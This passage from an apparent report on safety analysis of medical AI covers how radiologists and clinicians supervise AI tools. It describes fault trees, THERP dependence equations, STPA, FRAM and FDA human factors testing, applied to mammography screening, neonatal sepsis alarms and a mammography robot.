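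The model is attractive because each part has a clear meaning, but Strigini and colleagues found it hard to use. Readers may not notice and judge in separate steps, so researchers can't easily measure either rate. Readers may also judge a tumour differently if the tool pointed it out. A company can ask readers to look at the image first, but they may still be able to look at the marks straight away. If the screening company hid the marks until the reader had recorded a finding, its calculation would be more credible.

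### When the tool's silence changes the search

In the second way of working, the reader looks at the image and the marks together. The tool's output can influence everything the reader does, including how they search an unmarked image. Suppose that, in the invented figures, the reader's miss rate on unmarked images rises from 6% to 20% for easy cancers and from 60% to 80% for hard ones. The reader would then miss 4.2 of the 6 cancers the tool missed, or 70% instead of 51%.

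Strigini and colleagues' "sequential" model covers this case. It applies the corrected formula above to each class of cancers separately, then weights each result by how common the class is. Their worked example uses two classes, with figures they describe as realistic in size but not taken from any particular tool.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
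| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses if the tool missed | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses if the tool was right | 14% | 40% |

The reader misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in the clinic, where fewer cancers are difficult. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cases by 90% would lower the clinic's miss rate only to 18.7%, even though nine in ten cancers there are easy. The same reduction on difficult cases would lower it to 17.1%.

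This happens because a correct mark makes little difference to the reader on easy cases, where the miss rate falls from 18% to 14%. On difficult cases it falls from 90% to 40%. Strigini and colleagues call this gap t, and it allows a shorter form of the formula:

P(missed) = P(reader misses | tool right) + P(tool misses) × t

For the moderate reader in the screening clinic, this gives 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.077, which is again 4.62 of 60 cancers. The first term is the lowest miss rate the company could reach by improving the tool alone. Even if the tool never missed a cancer, the reader would still dismiss 3% of its marks, and the clinic would miss 1.8 of the 60 cancers. To go lower, the company would have to change how readers respond to marks.

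A large t can occur even when readers don't follow the tool. In the earlier table, the reader never saw the tool's output, yet missed 51% of the cancers that the tool missed and only 11% of those it found. This 40-point gap comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard cancers. Strigini and colleagues point out this problem and suggest calling t a "coherence index", which describes how often reader and tool agree without implying that one influences the other. The distinction matters to the company because a new display might reduce deference but would not make a faint tumour easier to see.

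Researchers need the same readers to examine the same cancers with and without the tool to separate the two causes. The older mammography study did this and found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues found that this average combined two opposite effects. With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

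The second result suggests that some readers missed the tumour because the tool hadn't marked it. This is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the boundaries between the groups after examining the data, and six readers are very few. They also found no significant effect among the cancers that the tool had failed to mark, where the loss should be clearest if this explanation is right. Alberdi's *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* followed up the same study to supply data for probabilistic models. Its experiments used many wrongly marked cancers, and radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with the tool than without it. Case difficulty and the tool's influence probably both contribute, but the older tool's figures can't show how much each would contribute with a current one.

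The model's predictions also depend on readers staying equally attentive when the tool improves. Strigini and colleagues thought attention was less likely to change in screening, because the tool's misses are so rare that readers might not notice an improvement. But readers do notice false marks, so a new version with fewer of them could change their behaviour much sooner.

### Borrowing error rates from other industries

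A manufacturer without data on its own readers might use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating the probability that a person fails at a task under given conditions. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd (2009) identified 72 possible tools and judged 17 of them, including four of the best known, potentially useful in hazardous industries.

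| Method | How the analyst gets a probability | Bell and Holroyd's comment |
|---|---|---|
| THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) | Divides the job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the steps in an event tree | Comprehensive, but can take considerable resources |
| HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) | Chooses a general type of task with a base error rate, then multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely | Relatively quick, and suitable for any industry |
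| SPAR-H, a simplified method for nuclear plants | Starts from one base rate for diagnosis or another for action, then multiplies it by ratings for conditions such as available time | Useful when a detailed assessment is unnecessary |
| CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) | Judges the working conditions as a whole, and from them how much control the person has over the situation | Needs further development |

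HEART makes such adjustments with a multiplier. Suppose a shortage of time could multiply an error rate by up to 11, and the analyst judges that a busy clinic has a tenth of the worst possible shortage. The multiplier is then (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2, which raises a base rate of 5% to 10%. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it relies on the analyst's opinion of how severe the shortage is.

Bell and Holroyd cite an independent 1997 validation that compared THERP, HEART and a third method. All three were reasonably accurate, and none was clearly better than the others. CREAM belongs to a second generation of methods that pay more attention to context, but nobody had validated that generation empirically when Bell and Holroyd wrote.

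The validation doesn't establish that the base rates apply to radiology. SPAR-H's base rate for an action is 0.001. An analyst who used it for reading unmarked mammograms would predict that readers miss one cancer in a thousand, whereas Strigini and colleagues say that readers may miss well over 10%. Finding a faint tumour is a difficult perceptual task that competent people often fail, whereas an operator who opens the wrong valve has failed at something that is normally easy.

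### THERP's equations for dependence

THERP's treatment of dependence looks like its most useful part here. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who wrote the THERP handbook for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, recognised that an operator who fails at one task is more likely to fail at the next. The analyst starts with k, the probability of failing the second task when nothing connects the two, then chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses that level's equation to calculate a higher probability. The table applies these equations to the reader's unaided miss rate of 15%.

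| Level of dependence | Equation | Reader's miss rate after a tool miss | Cancers that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.575 | 3.45 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The equations apply here only by analogy, because Swain and Guttmann meant them for successive human tasks, such as setting a valve and then checking it, and here the first failure is in software. An analyst using THERP chooses the level of dependence from features such as how close together the tasks are in time and space. These features are relevant when an operator carries a misunderstanding from one task to the next, but they don't indicate whether a tumour is faint. The equations also cover only the first branch of the tree. If the reader dismisses 3% of correct marks, every total in the last column rises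 by 1.62.

The table is still a useful check on the naive calculation, which assumes zero dependence. An analyst who makes that assumption should have to defend it, because the number of cancers missed by both could be almost seven times higher.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five equations are versions of one:

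P(second failure | first failure) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 5% at the low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. These values never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

An analyst with measurements can also solve the equation for a. If a reader who misses 15% of all cancers misses half of those that the tool missed, then a = (0.50 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 41%. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, pathologists erred in about 17% of cases without the model and in 78% of cases that the model got wrong, so a was nearly three-quarters. Neither result is close to one of THERP's three middle levels. An analyst who rounded 41% down to "moderate" would estimate 1.6 cancers missed by both instead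 of 3. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also object that THERP's levels do not span the range of dependence consistently. None of the equations can represent a reader who does better than usual on the cases that the tool misses.

Yang and Park estimated a for pairs of tasks that student operators performed in a simulated nuclear plant. In the eight pairs they present, it ranged from about 20% to 100%, so no single level would have fitted them all. These results are preliminary because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two in which both tasks failed, and the researchers assumed the value of k because they could not measure it. Pairs that used the same part of the display tended to have higher dependence. By analogy, this is a reason to be wary of a tool and a reader that work from the same image, but the study did not measure the size of the effect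 in mammography.

IDHEAS-DEP, newer guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, suits supervision better. The analyst first identifies what connects two failures and whether they are independent, partly dependent or completely dependent. If they are partly dependent, the analyst can model how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task. For the screening tool, the analyst would examine how a blank image affects the reader's expectations and search, then estimate the miss rate under those conditions. The estimate would still need data, but the analyst would know which experiment to run to collect it.

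### Objections to the numbers, and replies

This kind of calculation is open to criticism because the available human error data come mostly from nuclear power. A company can avoid this problem by measuring its own readers' error rates. Otherwise, it can at least do a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation over the plausible range of each uncertain value. The table shows the total number of cancers missed out of 60.

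| Reader misses, of the tool's misses | Dismisses 1% of correct marks | Dismisses 3% | Dismisses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 7.0 | 10.8 |

Some conclusions hold across much of this wide range. An unaided reader would miss 9 cancers. With the tool, the clinic misses fewer than that if the reader dismisses fewer than 5.6% of correct marks, even if the reader catches none of the cancers the tool misses. A company could therefore show that the tool reduces missed cancers without knowing how well readers catch its errors. Correct marks are also much easier to collect for a test, since there are nine for every miss. The tool alone would miss 6 cancers, and to claim that the reader improves on that, the company needs evidence on both how often readers dismiss correct marks and how often they catch the tool's misses.

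In a sensitivity analysis, the range for the reader's miss rate has to cover how readers perform after the tool has failed. If the company varied the rate between 10% and 20% because the unaided rate is 15%, every result would repeat the mistake of the naive calculation.

A second objection is that a fault tree uses fixed probabilities, while people's error rates change with experience. The simplest reply is to calculate the tree twice, once with error rates for new readers and once with rates for readers who have used the tool for a year, if anyone has measured the difference. When the order and timing of events matter over a span of minutes, analysts can use dynamic fault trees, which model how a situation develops over time.

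Suppose an insulin pump overdoses its wearer at night, and an alarm has a 40% chance of waking them in each ten-minute period. The chance that they are still asleep after half an hour is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. An ordinary fault tree with the single event "wearer does not respond" would not show how this chance falls with time, or how a louder alarm in the first ten minutes would change it. The multiplication assumes that the periods are independent, but someone who has slept through the alarm for ten minutes is probably a heavy sleeper, and is less likely than average to wake in the next ten.

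Dynamic methods also need more detailed data than most human reliability methods provide. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues explain in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that dynamic analysis typically works with single tasks or parts of tasks, whereas most methods calculate one probability for a whole failure, and that there was no clear guidance on how to convert between the two.

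Fault trees also treat each event as either happening or not, but a reader's search can be thorough, hurried or absent, and a suspicion can be strong or faint. Bayesian networks can represent such degrees. They are diagrams of factors joined by arrows, and each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors leading into it. For the screening tool, arrows would run from how hard the cancer is to detect to both the tool's result and the reader's, and from the tool's result to the reader's.

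The network can then use a finding about one factor to update the probabilities of the others. Before anyone sees the tool's result, the chance that a given cancer is hard is one in six. If the tool has missed it, the chance is five in six, because five of the tool's six misses are hard cancers. The reader's expected miss rate therefore rises from 15% to 51%, even without the arrow from the tool to the reader. The analyst can add that arrow to estimate separately how the reader is affected when the tool doesn't flag a cancer, which a single conditional probability in a fault tree does not allow.

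The disadvantage is that this method needs many more probabilities. With two levels of difficulty, three possible tool outputs, three levels of workload and three of experience, the reader's table has 54 combinations. The fault tree needed only two figures about the reader, and even those are hard to obtain. The probabilities for most of the 54 combinations would have to come from expert judgement, and a detailed diagram could make them look better supported than they are.

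There seem to be few published examples from medical AI that might help with these choices. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight from May 2026, is applied to automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, but it does not use a fault tree or calculate how often the wearer and the device would fail together. Yang and Park's data, from the same year, come from a simulated nuclear plant. The most relevant models are those of Strigini, Povyakalo and their colleagues, but they are more than a decade old and concern a mammography tool that predates current AI. A company could reuse their equations for its own tool, but it would have to measure every probability again.

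## Analysing supervision as part of a control system

FMEA and fault trees treat the reader, like the tool, as a part that can fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies industrial accidents, argue that this is the wrong way to model a person, even when the error rates are accurate. They and others give three reasons: a supervisor's behaviour depends on feedback and workload, people adapt over time, and harm can arise even when every part of a system works as specified.

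### Is the reader a component?

The flight simulations described earlier support the claim about workload, because volunteers monitored the automation much better when they had no other task. The same person therefore has different failure rates under different conditions. Equipment failure rates also vary with conditions. A valve may stick more often in the cold, for example, and engineers adjust its failure rate for temperature. People differ from equipment more in feedback, since a reader may search less carefully because the tool is reliable, while a reliable pump doesn't make the valve next to it more likely to stick. A manufacturer that improves its tool may therefore also change the reader's error rate, and a list of separate rates for each part leaves that effect out.

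The evidence that supervisors adapt over months is weaker, at least in medicine, where the two colonoscopy studies described earlier disagree. Adaptation can also be useful. For example, a reader who learned that the tool tends to miss faint tumours in dense tissue could search there first. Whether readers adapt well or badly presumably depends on what they learn about the tool from experience, and so again on the feedback they receive.

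The screening clinic case supports the claim that harm can arise when everything works as specified, since the tool's specification allows some misses and a reader who keeps to the quota can miss the same cancers. It is less clear that this counts against fault trees, because an analyst can enter "the tool leaves the cancer unmarked" as an event without calling it a malfunction, as in the previous section's tree. But that tree gives only the probability that the reader does not find the cancer. It doesn't show that readers might search less because they never hear about the cancers they missed, so it gives the manufacturer no reason to change the feedback readers get.

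Human reliability analysts reply that they never assumed people fail the way mechanical parts do. Their methods adjust for working conditions, and Hollnagel himself designed one of them, CREAM. The analysts treat an error probability as a forecast of how often people will fail at a task under stated conditions, not as a claim about how the mind works. Manufacturers need such forecasts because ISO 14971 requires them to estimate risks, and they can't use a feedback diagram to estimate whether the clinic will miss 3 cancers or 9.

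Analysts need numbers, but they have to state the conditions before they can choose an error rate. With an AI device, those conditions include how much the reader has come to trust it, so analysts also have to work out how that trust might change. They can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to do this, and then estimate probabilities.

### The four steps of STPA

In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed a model of accidents in which safety emerges from the interactions among people, technology and their environment. She and John Thomas later based STPA on this model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the four steps of STPA and adapts them to AI.

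In the first step, the analyst lists losses, which can be anything that matters to the people concerned. For the screening clinic, these include a woman's life or health and public trust in screening. The analyst then lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. This is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation than to what it calls a hazard. Two are enough here:

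- H1: A woman with a visible cancer leaves screening with an all-clear.
- H2: The clinic recalls a healthy woman for further tests.

The analyst also draws a boundary around whatever the designers can influence. For the clinic, they might include the tool, the reader, the quota and the reporting of results, and leave out the tumour's growth.

The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm, takes control actions that constrain a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses these actions using a process model, which is its internal picture of the process. A person's process model is called a mental model. According to Rismani and colleagues, a controller needs a goal, actions that can achieve it, current information about the process, and an understanding of how the process behaves. The table shows a simple control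 structure for the clinic.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic management | The reader's work | Sets the quota and the reading protocol | Reading times, recall rates, and yearly totals of cancers diagnosed after an all-clear |
| Administrator | The tool | Sets the marking threshold and installs updates | Error messages |
| Reader | The woman's care | Issues an all-clear or a recall | The images, the tool's marks, and biopsy results for recalled women |

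The feedback in the last row is incomplete, because the reader learns from biopsy results what happened to the women they recalled, but not what happened to the women they sent home.

The tool's marks appear as feedback because the reader is free to ignore them. If the clinic made readers justify in writing every mark they dismissed, disagreeing with the tool would take more work than agreeing. The tool would then constrain the reader and belong above them in the control structure, even though the software was the same.

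In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take it, take it when it is unsafe, or take it too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action is continuous, the controller might also stop it too soon or continue it too long. A complete description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the action, the way in which it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. Here are four for the reader:

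| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The reader does not recall a woman whose images show a cancer that the tool left unmarked | H1 |
| Taken when unsafe | The reader recalls a healthy woman when the only reason is a false mark | H2 |
| Too early | The reader issues an all-clear before the tool has finished its analysis, when it was about to mark a cancer | H1 |
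| Stopped too soon | The reader stops searching an unmarked image when it contains a cancer they have not yet reached | H1 |

A team that had already gone through SHERPA's list of errors would have found most of these. The fourth step adds more, because the analyst looks for circumstances that could lead the controller to each unsafe action, such as missing feedback, a wrong mental model or a poor way of making decisions. The resulting explanations are called loss scenarios.

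### How missing feedback can produce complacency

The following scenario, again with invented figures, leads to the last action in the table. It assumes that the reader acts on all 54 of the tool's correct marks.

1. A radiologist starts using the tool and searches every unmarked image in full. In the first 10,000 screens, the tool misses six cancers and the reader finds three of them.
2. The other three women receive an all-clear. They develop symptoms over the next two years, and other hospitals diagnose them. The clinic learns of these cancers only as part of a yearly total, which doesn't name the reader or record what the tool displayed.
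3. The reader therefore knows of 57 cancers, and the tool marked 54 of them. It appears to find 95% of cancers, although it really finds 90%.
4. The clinic adds to the daily list. The reader saves time where the risk seems lowest, on the unmarked images.
5. In the next 10,000 screens, the reader finds only one of the tool's six misses. The tool now appears to find 98% of cancers, although it hasn't changed.
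6. The reader stops searching an unmarked image after a few seconds. It contains a visible cancer, and the woman goes home with an all-clear.

The tool's apparent performance follows from a short formula:

apparent share of cancers found = 54 / (54 + tool misses that the reader finds)

A reader who found none of the tool's misses would think it was perfect. The reader's only evidence about the misses comes from their own searches, so searching less makes the tool look better, which seems to justify searching even less. Moray's strategy for checking depends on a reasonable estimate of how often the device fails, and this reader's estimate gets worse as they act on it.

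The analyst then turns the scenario into a safety requirement. For example, it might require the clinic to show readers every cancer diagnosed after an all-clear, with the original images and a record of the tool's output. The manufacturer can build the record into the tool, but the hospital has to trace the cases. Three cases a year, some of them two years late, would teach a reader little, so the clinic could pool the cases of all its readers. Even then, better feedback would correct the reader's beliefs but wouldn't make the search less tedious.

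### France and Thomas's model of a human controller

The original method gave analysts limited guidance on why a person would choose an unsafe action. In 2017 Megan France, working with Thomas at MIT, developed an extension for human controllers and demonstrated it on automated parking. It separates what a person believes, how they came to believe it, and how they choose an action given those beliefs. The beliefs can be about the current state of the process, how the process behaves, or the environment. The table applies these distinctions to the reader.

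| Part of the model | Question for the analyst | Possible problem in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the current state | What does the reader think the tool has just done? | The reader takes a failed analysis for a blank result |
| Belief about behaviour | What does the reader think the tool can do? | The reader expects it to mark enlarged lymph nodes |
| Belief about the environment | What does the reader think is happening around them? | The reader thinks a colleague will also read the images |
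| Updating of beliefs | What has taught the reader this? | The training described an older version of the tool |
| Choice of action | Why choose this action, given those beliefs? | The reader knows that the tool misses cancers but has 40 screens left before lunch |

The last row helps keep an analyst from blaming every error on ignorance. If the reader already knows that the tool misses cancers, another training course on its weaknesses won't help much, but a shorter list might. The model also helps distinguish the complacent reader in the scenario, who has a wrong belief about how the tool behaves, from the biased reader, who has seen the suspicious density. For the biased reader, the analyst has to ask why the missing mark outweighed the density in the reader's decision.

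The extension is less useful when a reader looks straight at a tumour and doesn't recognise it, because the reader's beliefs about the tool may all be correct. A more accurate mental model might make the reader look longer, but it would not make a faint tumour easier to see. Analysts also have to interview or observe readers to find out what they believe, because otherwise the table contains only the analysts' guesses.

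### An early-warning system for infants

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, two of them medical. One of the medical systems is a Dutch hospital's model that predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening condition, in preterm infants before clinicians suspect it. An early alarm could lead to earlier treatment, but a false alarm could expose an infant to the harmful effects of unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital was running the model in shadow mode, so clinicians were not yet using its output.

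The researchers drew two control structures for the system's clinical use. In one, the physician may ignore the system, so the physician is at the top and the alarm is feedback. In the other, the hospital requires physicians to use the system, so it is above the physician and the alarm is a control action. They identified 12 unsafe control actions across three relationships: the physician ordering a blood test, the physician diagnosing and treating the infant, and the system alerting the physician.

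Several of the scenarios concern oversight. A physician may assume that an infant is at low risk because no alarm has sounded, and so diagnose sepsis too late. This is the same mistake as assuming that an unmarked mammogram is normal. Frequent false alarms may also lead clinicians to ignore or disable the alerts, and so miss the correct ones. In both cases, the results of an accuracy test of the model alone could look acceptable, because the harm depends on how the physician responds.

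The researchers list as a hazard training data with clinical features that exist only because physicians already suspected sepsis. For example, a physician who suspects sepsis may order extra tests, and a model could learn to treat those tests as signs of the disease. The model would then tend to raise an alarm only when the physician was already worried. The model and the physician would miss the same infants, and this dependence makes it wrong to multiply their separate error rates in a fault tree. An analyst who started from the alarm screen would be unlikely to find this cause in the training data.

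The evidence behind the scenarios is thin. The lead author relied on published articles and conversations with two people who helped build the model, and the clinical use was simulated. The diagrams leave out nurses and parents for simplicity, although a nurse might be the first to notice that an infant is deteriorating. The scenarios therefore describe plausible errors by clinicians, but the analysis does not show whether clinicians make any of them.

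The second medical case is an artificial pancreas whose AI would set insulin doses without human approval. The researchers found 17 unsafe control actions, such as giving a dose that is too large or too late. In their diagram, the patient receives insulin and supplies glucose readings but controls nothing. To count the patient as a safeguard, a manufacturer would have to add them as a controller, with a way to stop the pump and the information needed to know when to stop it.

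### A robot that positions women for mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that would help to take mammograms. MammoBot is a prototype with two arms that hold patients with reduced upper-body strength in position, which staff can't do because of the radiation. The radiographer supervises the robot, and either the radiographer or the patient can tell it to stop.

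The researchers first mapped the procedure in eight stages with the help of radiographers, radiologists, robot engineers and people with lived experience. They then used SHARD to analyse technical and procedural problems. In SHARD, the analyst asks what would happen if each step did not occur, occurred when it should not, came too early or too late, or had the wrong value. The researchers used STPA only for unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient.

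The SHARD analysis revealed problems such as a spoken "stop" that the robot fails to recognise or processes too slowly. STPA yielded 35 unsafe control actions, plus seven common errors that can occur at any stage, including excessive trust in automation. A radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or accept the patient's posture before it is stable. The patient, by contrast, might move because the robot startles her, or be too frightened to say that it hurts. The researchers note that a patient would meet the robot only once every three years, so she has little chance to learn from experience how to recognise abnormal behaviour. The fact that she can stop the robot is therefore weak evidence that she will do so in time.

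The researchers conclude that many hazards come from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than broken components. This fits Leveson's argument but doesn't test it, because they applied STPA only to human actions and so could not have found a fault such as a broken sensor. The two methods also overlapped. The SHARD table already includes staff forgetting to check whether the patient is all right, so the 35 actions from STPA are not all additional findings.

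The analyses led to eight new requirements: three from STPA alone, three from SHARD alone and two from both. The most convincing ones depend less on human vigilance. One requires the x-ray to stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Another requires the system to show when an automated judgement, such as posture detection, is still provisional.

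Some of the other recommendations are circular. The table's recommendation for the common error of trusting the automation too much is to require human confirmation, and its recommendation for one action caused by automation bias is to encourage human oversight. But a radiographer who trusts the robot too much can confirm a movement without looking at it. Independent monitoring, which the same table lists as a way to detect the common error, is better because it doesn't rely on the person whose judgement is in doubt.

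### FRAM and the variability of ordinary work

Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from how people normally get the work done. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as "search the images", and asks how each varies from day to day. In his 2012 book on the method, Hollnagel gives every function six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, control (such as a protocol), and time. The output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another, so variation spreads through the work. Hollnagel calls it functional resonance when several ordinary variations combine to produce a large effect.

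For the reader's search, the input is the images, the precondition is that the tool has finished, and the output is a list of findings. The reader's attention is a resource, the reading protocol controls the search, and the quota limits the time. Suppose that one Friday a colleague is ill, the images arrive an hour late, and an administrator has just raised the marking threshold to reduce false marks. The reader has more images to read in less time, and more of them are unmarked. Moving faster through the unmarked images is a sensible response to each change on its own. But the tool also leaves more cancers unmarked at the higher threshold, so more cancers depend on the reader's search on a day when the reader searches less. An FMEA might list each of these changes in its own row and give each a low score.

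Analysts using FRAM also examine what usually goes right. If experienced readers slow down for dense breast tissue regardless of what the tool shows, that habit may be catching cancers that the tool misses. A company could disrupt this habit without knowing it existed, for example by adding a timer that prompts readers to move on after a minute.

### The York comparison

The University of York compared FRAM with two other methods in a project on automated drug infusion. According to the university's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the project examined how well current methods could assess highly automated equipment for giving intravenous drugs in intensive care. The university's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a page of practical guidance, presents the results.

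The other two methods were SHERPA, the error classification used earlier for the reader's tasks, and the Safety Modelling, Assurance and Reporting Toolset (SMART), an NHS hazard analysis. SMART uses bowtie diagrams, which place a hazard in the centre, the barriers that should prevent it on one side, and the barriers that should limit its consequences on the other. The table gives York's example of an issue that each method would typically raise, along with each method's strengths and weaknesses.

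| Method | Typical issue | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Doctors rarely write complete prescriptions, although official guidance says they should | Explains why staff depart from the rules, often for good reason | Does not concentrate on rare events with severe consequences |
| SHERPA | A nurse puts the label on the wrong syringe | Identifies errors in detail, with the conditions that make them likely, and draws on frontline staff | Largely leaves out technical problems, such as a network failure that cuts off the pump |
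| SMART | The pump wrongly assumes that it may act outside clinical guidelines | Shows how many barriers there are and how good they are | Is less likely to pick up trade-offs and psychological detail |

For the screening tool, FRAM might best explain why radiologists hurry through unmarked images, and SHERPA might best describe the errors that follow. SMART would show the radiologist's review as a barrier and could list workload as a factor that degrades it. But a diagram that shows the tool and the radiologist as two barriers in a row can give the false impression that they fail independently.

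The table describes what each method directs attention to. It doesn't count the hazards each method found or missed, because such a count wouldn't reliably show which method finds the most. York warns that no study of this kind can avoid confounding. Different analysts get different results with the same method, and an analyst who tries several methods on the same case learns about the case along the way. A clinician in the room may also mention an important problem by chance, whatever method the team is using.

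Hospitals in England, as well as manufacturers, may have to choose a method of hazard analysis. Two NHS standards, in editions from 2018, cover the clinical safety of health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their systems. Each party has to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. The standards do not specify which method of analysis to use.

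DCB0160 is useful for analysing supervision because the hospital controls much of what the manufacturer can only assume. For example, a manufacturer can state in its risk file that readers need enough time, while the hospital can record its actual reading quota in its own hazard log and change that quota. Neither document would be of much use, however, if each organisation recorded the reader's attention as the other's responsibility.

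### No probabilities, and little evidence of better devices

STPA and FRAM don't produce probabilities. Suppose the screening company can afford only one of two improvements. Better feedback would help readers find four of the tool's six misses instead of three. A clearer display would cut the share of correct marks that readers dismiss from 3% to 1%. Each would prevent about one missed cancer in 10,000 screens, so the company should choose the cheaper one. An STPA would link both problems to H1 but could not show that the two improvements would help about equally. The company would have to return to the fault tree and measure how readers behave.

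The lists of scenarios also grow quickly. Rismani and colleagues say it is usually easy to find at least two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action. At that rate, the 12 actions in the infant study would produce 24 to 60 scenarios, and the 35 in the mammography study would produce 70 to 175. Severity ratings don't shorten the list much, since Stefanakos and colleagues rated 19 of their 35 actions as high hazards.

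The results depend heavily on the analyst, who decides where to set the boundary, whom to include and what counts as a loss. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They also note that a diagram of control and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly. For instance, two radiologists who discuss a difficult image are not controlling each other, but a junior reader may drop a correct suspicion because a senior colleague disagrees. The method also takes time and expertise. Benali and Caleb-Solly used it on a robot that hands over medicine, and they note in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) that analysts have to adapt it to each task.

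There is little evidence that these methods make devices safer. Stefanakos and colleagues say that STPA is often considered to find all the causes that older methods find and more, but their study does not test that claim because they used SHARD alongside it. They describe their requirements as inputs to later verification and have not yet tested them with users. Rismani and colleagues piloted their guidelines with students, which could show whether people understood the instructions but not whether following them would reduce patient harm in hospitals.

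In a more informative study, two groups of teams would analyse the same device, one group using STPA and the other FMEA, and researchers would count how many of the problems each group predicted appeared when radiologists used the device. Each group would need several teams, because with only one team per method, a better result might be due to the team's skill rather than the method.

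## Testing and monitoring whether supervision works

Whichever method the company uses, its hazard analysis of the screening tool will assume that the reader will notice a cancer the tool has missed. That assumption is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which readers, which cancers, what working conditions or how often. A testable version might be that screening radiologists, reading at the clinic's normal pace, recall at least five in six of the women whose cancers the released version of the tool leaves unmarked. Five in six is roughly the catch rate that would lower the risk by one frequency band. The company should set this threshold before seeing any results, and it will need more than one test to cover the whole claim.

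| Question | Test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers know that an unmarked image can contain a cancer? | Knowledge task | Readers may not act on what they know |
| Does the display mislead them? | Human factors validation | Too few people to measure a rate |
| How often do they catch the tool's errors? | Reader study on images where the tool failed | Readers know that someone is testing them |
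| Do they still catch them a year later? | Planted cases and audits in working clinics | Slow, and dependent on the hospital |

### Human factors validation

In human factors validation, intended users work with the final device under realistic conditions while observers record what goes wrong. In its 2016 human factors guidance, whose framework the current edition keeps, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. General radiologists and breast specialists might count as two groups, because their different experience could affect how they use the tool. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour before the test, or a day or more for some devices, because people forget what they have learned.

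The FDA recommends that test participants not think aloud, as they often do in early design tests, because people don't work that way. A radiologist who had to describe each part of an image would probably search more of it than usual. The FDA also recommends including distractions if they could affect use, so the screening company might add phone calls and a full worklist. The test should also include rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm, such as an unmarked image that contains a cancer.

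Afterwards, the observers ask the reader neutral, open questions about each error. The answers may show whether the reader never looked at the tumour or saw it but deferred to the tool, although people sometimes can't explain an error or don't know they made one. Recording how long the reader searched would help, but the FDA advises against timing tasks that the manufacturer has not defined in advance as time-critical. The company may therefore have to measure search time in a separate study.

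The FDA lets a manufacturer set aside an error as a "test artifact" if unrealistic test conditions caused it. In one of its hypothetical examples, a participant doesn't check an expiry date because they don't expect the test to include expired components. A manufacturer could use the same reasoning to dismiss the most important failure in a test of supervision. A reader who misses a cancer the AI didn't mark might say they assumed the manufacturer would demonstrate a tool that worked. Readers in a clinic are likely to assume the same about a tool their hospital has bought, so the manufacturer should count the miss.

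### Finding information and applying it

Observers can't see whether a reader understands the tool, so the FDA recommends testing knowledge tasks with open questions, such as "What does it mean when the tool marks nothing?" A reader who answers "the image is normal" has misunderstood the tool. Even a correct answer may not mean the reader will use the tool safely. In the FDA's example of a blood glucose meter, several participants knew the risk of infection and had read the warning, but skipped the disinfectant wipe because "that's just not how I do it".

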